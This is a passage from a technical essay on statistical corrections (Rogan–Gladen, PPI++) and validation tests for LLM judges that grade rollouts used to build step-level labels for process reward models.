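PPI requires the calibration set to be a random sample of the outputs that need correcting. Rogan–Gladen requires only that f and r be the same in the calibration set and those outputs, so the share of good outputs can differ. Lee and colleagues simulated calibration sets in which 25% to 75% of the outputs were good, while the true share in the outputs under test was 50%. This mismatch biased the PPI estimate but not the Rogan–Gladen one. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which proposes its own method of mapping judge scores onto human ones, also found that Rogan–Gladen handles such a mismatch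 better. That method's estimates were off by up to 0.14 in either direction, while the average bias of Rogan–Gladen stayed below 0.007.

This matters for step labels because the share of good rollouts differs from step to step. With constant error rates, the clinic judge's approval rate averages 0.473 over the five steps, while the success rate averages 0.39. PPI with a calibration set drawn from all five steps subtracts the difference, 0.083, from every label, which leaves the fall at step 3 at 0.28. Rogan–Gladen restores it to 0.40.

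### Small J and borrowed calibration sets

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, nonetheless recommend PPI++ over Rogan–Gladen. Assuming that the calibration set is a random sample of the outputs, they prove that PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations, both corrections removed most of the bias, though Rogan–Gladen left more when experts had graded only about 20 of 2,000 outputs. When J was 0.2, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

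They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a random 10% of the votes as the calibration set. J was between 0.14 and 0.46. Rogan–Gladen's 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, so they barely narrowed down the win rate. PPI++'s intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true win rate close to the intended 90% of the time.

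The two teams disagree mainly because they assume different sources for the calibration set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator when the calibration set comes from another model and λ is set to remove the bias. The judge shrinks every difference to J times its size, so any method that uses another model's calibration set has to divide by J to undo this.

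Borrowing also fails if the judge treats the two models differently. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions, using two judges that read the reasoning with the final answer letter removed. On biology questions, Mistral Large rejected 25% of Gemma's right answers but only 1% of Qwen's. J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The table gives estimates, made with a calibration set of about 240 questions, of how much more accurate Gemma was than Qwen.

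| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.048 |
| Uncorrected approval rates | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Rogan–Gladen, both models corrected with Qwen's error rates | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model with its own error rates | −0.002 | −0.066 |
| PPI++, each model with its own calibration set | +0.149 | +0.137 |

Correcting with borrowed error rates produced a larger error than no correction, and the intervals around those wrong estimates excluded zero. Rogan–Gladen with separate error rates reflected the uncertainty better, but its interval was too wide to be useful, running from −0.64 to +0.53 with Mistral Large. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the size by a factor of about three.

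Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a calibration set, but finding similar values doesn't guarantee that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was small enough to be chance, yet the borrowed calibration still produced a clear gap between two models that were practically tied. *Causal Judge Evaluation* automates a similar precaution by applying its correction only after checking that the calibration data carry over.

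In a labeling pipeline, a new completer is a new model in Fiedler's sense. Zhou and colleagues found that judges catch fewer of a stronger model's mistakes, so a calibration set from last month's completer could be badly misleading if the completer has since improved. Experts therefore have to grade some new rollouts after each update, which removes much of the saving.

### Right on average and wrong at every step

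Completers aren't the only source of mismatch, because f and r can also differ between prefixes written by the same completer. Rearranging Fiedler's formula for a borrowed calibration set gives the error at one step. Let f and r be the rates for rollouts from that prefix, and let f_c, r_c and J_c come from the calibration set:

- error in estimated q = [(f − f_c) × (1 − q) − (r − r_c) × q] / J_c

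In the version of the clinic example where the misread survey figure persuades the judge, f is 0.20 after steps 1 and 2 and 0.70 after steps 3 to 5. If experts grade a very large calibration set with equal numbers of rollouts from all five steps, the pooled f is 0.58, r is 0.10 and J is 0.32.

| Step | True success rate | Approval rate | Rogan–Gladen, pooled | PPI, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
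| 2 | 0.65 | 0.655 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Both corrections get the average exactly right but still rank the three flawed steps above the two sound ones. Rogan–Gladen harms the ranking more than no correction does, because dividing by 0.32 roughly triples the gap between steps 2 and 3 in the wrong direction.

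Averages can hide individual errors in audits too. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to decide whether items recommended by language models exist in a catalog. The judge wrongly accepted 8 items and wrongly rejected 16, but these errors partly canceled, so the overall rate moved by only 0.04. The paper notes that this small shift limits the error in the rate but does not show that the judge is reliable on single items. Too few calibration labels can also produce impossible corrected rates. For one catalog, experts had labeled only three items as missing, and three of the four rates corrected with Rogan–Gladen were negative.

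With f = 0.70, the right value for step 3, the formula does return 0.25. But J at that step is only 0.20, so an estimate from eight rollouts has a standard deviation of 0.77. The value of f also has to be estimated. If experts grade rollouts from step 3 until they find 50 bad ones, which takes about 67 rollouts, their estimate of f is accurate to about ± 0.13, which makes the corrected success rate uncertain by ± 0.48. The same 67 grades measure the success rate directly to ± 0.10, so experts who have estimated f at a prefix no longer need the judge there.

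A compromise is to estimate error rates for groups of similar outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest separating short responses from long ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sorts outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates f and r within each group. This should help if the judge is less confident when it errs, but a judge that has accepted the 8% figure may be as confident about rollouts with that figure as about good ones.

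Difficulty ratings seem to help only a little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated the difficulty of each item they classified. Adjusting for these ratings removed 0% to 35% of the excess variance in the models' errors, partly because the models rated almost everything as easy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same risk in content moderation, where a validation set collected for convenience gives the wrong correction if the labeler errs more on risky posts with a wide audience.

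Grouping the rollouts that repeat the misread figure would fix the clinic labels, but a team can define that group only after someone notices the misreading. Correction therefore can't replace tests that look for such errors.

### Comparing the labels with human step labels

The most direct test is to compare the Monte Carlo labels with human labels on a sample of steps, as Math-Shepherd did with 160 steps. Raw agreement can be misleading when most steps are good, as it was for MAHALO's judge. A better summary is the share of good steps that get a positive label minus the share of bad steps that do, which is J computed on labels instead of verdicts.

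Annotators have to assess what the label is meant to measure. If the label is meant to find mistakes, they should judge the step. If it is meant to estimate the success rate, they should grade the finished rollouts, preferably the ones the judge graded. If experts grade eight rollouts from each of 40 prefixes, the 320 grades are too few to measure the success rate at each prefix but enough to show whether the judge's mistakes cluster at certain prefixes. If f is constant at 0.20, the judge has about a 0.2% chance of approving at least five of six bad rollouts from one prefix. If f is 0.70 at that prefix, the chance is 42%. Even one or two such prefixes among the 40 would be strong evidence against a constant f.

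The annotators should not see the judge's verdicts, because seeing them pulls people towards agreeing with the judge. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labeling form displayed them.

Labels that pass this test track expert opinion on the kinds of steps in the sample. The test can miss rare errors, since a random sample of 200 steps contains only about four cases of a persuasive misreading that occurs in 2% of steps. It also misses errors that fool the experts. For example, an annotator who doesn't open the patient survey will accept the 8% figure, just as the judge did. Large human-labeled sets also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi report that wrong reference answers affect about 20% of the labels in PRM800K.

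### Inserting errors on purpose

When an error is rare, a team can create it deliberately. The team writes a second version of a sound step with a known mistake, runs rollouts from both versions and checks that the label falls. In the clinic example, the two versions of step 3 state that 38% and 8% of patients have no internet access. Assuming the success rate after the correct version is still 0.65, the label falls if the judge's error rates are constant but rises with the persuaded judge. That rise shows a fault that no pooled correction would reveal.

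One pair is weak evidence, because even with constant error rates, the flawed version gets the lower soft label from eight rollouts only about 82% of the time. Over 30 pairs, the average fall in the soft label is accurate to about ± 0.09, precise enough to detect a fall of 0.28. The results need splitting by type of error, because a judge that catches every arithmetic slip but no misread sources could still produce a large average fall.

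Another useful test is to insert a change that should not affect the label, such as a rewording or an empty phrase. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhao and colleagues in which single symbols or generic openers such as "Thought Process:" made judges approve worthless answers. The average false-acceptance rate was 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, the model MAHALO uses as its judge, and 14.6% for GPT-4o. If a label rises after such an addition, something other than quality is affecting it. Inserting a sound but unfamiliar method is also useful because it tests for false rejections.

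If the label doesn't fall, the judge may not be at fault. A strong completer may repair the inserted error in most rollouts, so that the true success rate barely changes and the label is right. Expert grades on a few of those rollouts show whether this happened. Passing the test shows only that the labels respond to the errors the team thought of. Inserted errors, like the altered numbers in AceMath's calibration set, may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

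### Changing the judge, then the completer

A second judge can regrade the stored rollouts without new sampling. If the two sets of labels rank the steps differently, at least one judge has misgraded some rollouts, and the steps whose rank changes are the ones to send to experts. For example, if the second judge approves only 30% of the bad rollouts that contain the misread figure, its approval rate at step 3 is 0.45, which is below the rate at step 2, whereas the first judge's rate at step 3 is above it.

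Agreement among judges is much weaker evidence, because they share mistakes. In Kohli's panel of nine, five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent ones on average, and the other four added 0.22. Changing the prompt or the temperature, or letting the judges reason in writing, made little difference.

Better ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. Kohli tried weighting each judge's vote by the judge's accuracy, and also tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes. Even with access to the right answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. The judges also shared a bias. When all nine were wrong, they had called the pair of sentences contradictory about half the time, although only 16.5% of all pairs were contradictory.

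Other work has found that panels of small, diverse models outperform a single large judge. Kohli attributes this to comparing the panels with the average judge, which a panel usually beats, rather than with the best one. For labeling rollouts, this suggests first using the calibration set to find the best judge. If a second judge is used to check the first, their errors should overlap as little as possible. The correlation between two judges' errors in Kohli's panel ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so the choice of pair matters.

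Changing the completer requires a full new set of rollouts, and the results are harder to interpret because the success rate changes too. How the steps rank by success rate within a solution is more informative than the rates themselves. If step 3 ranks lowest with both completers, its label probably isn't an artifact of one model's weaknesses.

A new completer doesn't stop the judge from missing the misread figure, however, because the figure is in the prefix, which the judge sees whichever model writes the rest. Running two judges on rollouts from two completers helps to separate the causes. If the order changes with the judge for both completers, the judges are grading the same text differently. If it changes with the completer for both judges, the completers differ in what they can do after that step, or they make errors that are easier or harder to catch.

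### Labeling the same steps with a checker and a judge

In mathematics or programming, a team can isolate the judge's effect on the step labels. It takes steps that people have already labeled, samples eight rollouts from each, and grades every rollout with both an answer checker and the judge. The judge doesn't see the reference answer, since it wouldn't have one in open-ended work. Each step's two labels come from the same rollouts, so any difference between them is due to the graders.

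Suppose people marked 100 steps as wrong, and the majority labels are negative for 80 of them when the checker grades the rollouts and for 60 when the judge does. The checker's labels miss 20 steps, mostly because completers repaired the error, and a perfect judge's labels would miss them too. The judge's labels miss 20 more because the judge replaced the checker. Comparing the two sets of labels on steps that people marked as sound shows how many good steps get negative labels because the judge rejected correct rollouts.

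The checker also needs some scrutiny. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. In another audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Experts can review only the rollouts on which the judge and the checker disagree.

No published study seems to have run this test. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen came closest by comparing rollout, judge and human labels, but their judge graded steps, not rollouts. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) produced 100,000 examples by checking the answers of rollouts and another 100,000 by asking GPT-4o to rate each step as good, neutral or bad, so it did not use a model to grade rollouts either.

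The Qwen results suggest that the outcome would depend on problem difficulty. On GSM8K's grade-school questions, the model trained on rollout labels found errors with an F1 score of 74.0, compared with 60.9 for the model trained on the judge's verdicts and 68.2 for the one trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH's Olympiad-level problems, the scores were 19.8 for rollout labels, 36.1 for the judge's verdicts and 44.3 for human labels. A test that used only easy problems would overstate how well rollout labels work on hard ones.

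A pass would show that the judge can replace the checker on problems where a checker exists. It would be weaker evidence for essays and plans, because a judge can often solve a mathematics problem itself and compare answers, but it can't do that for a clinic recommendation. A failure would be more informative, since a judge that spoils the labels on problems with definite answers is unlikely to do better on problems without them. The test is fairly small, as 500 labeled steps need 4,000 rollouts and 4,000 judge calls, and PRM800K's human labels are already openly available.
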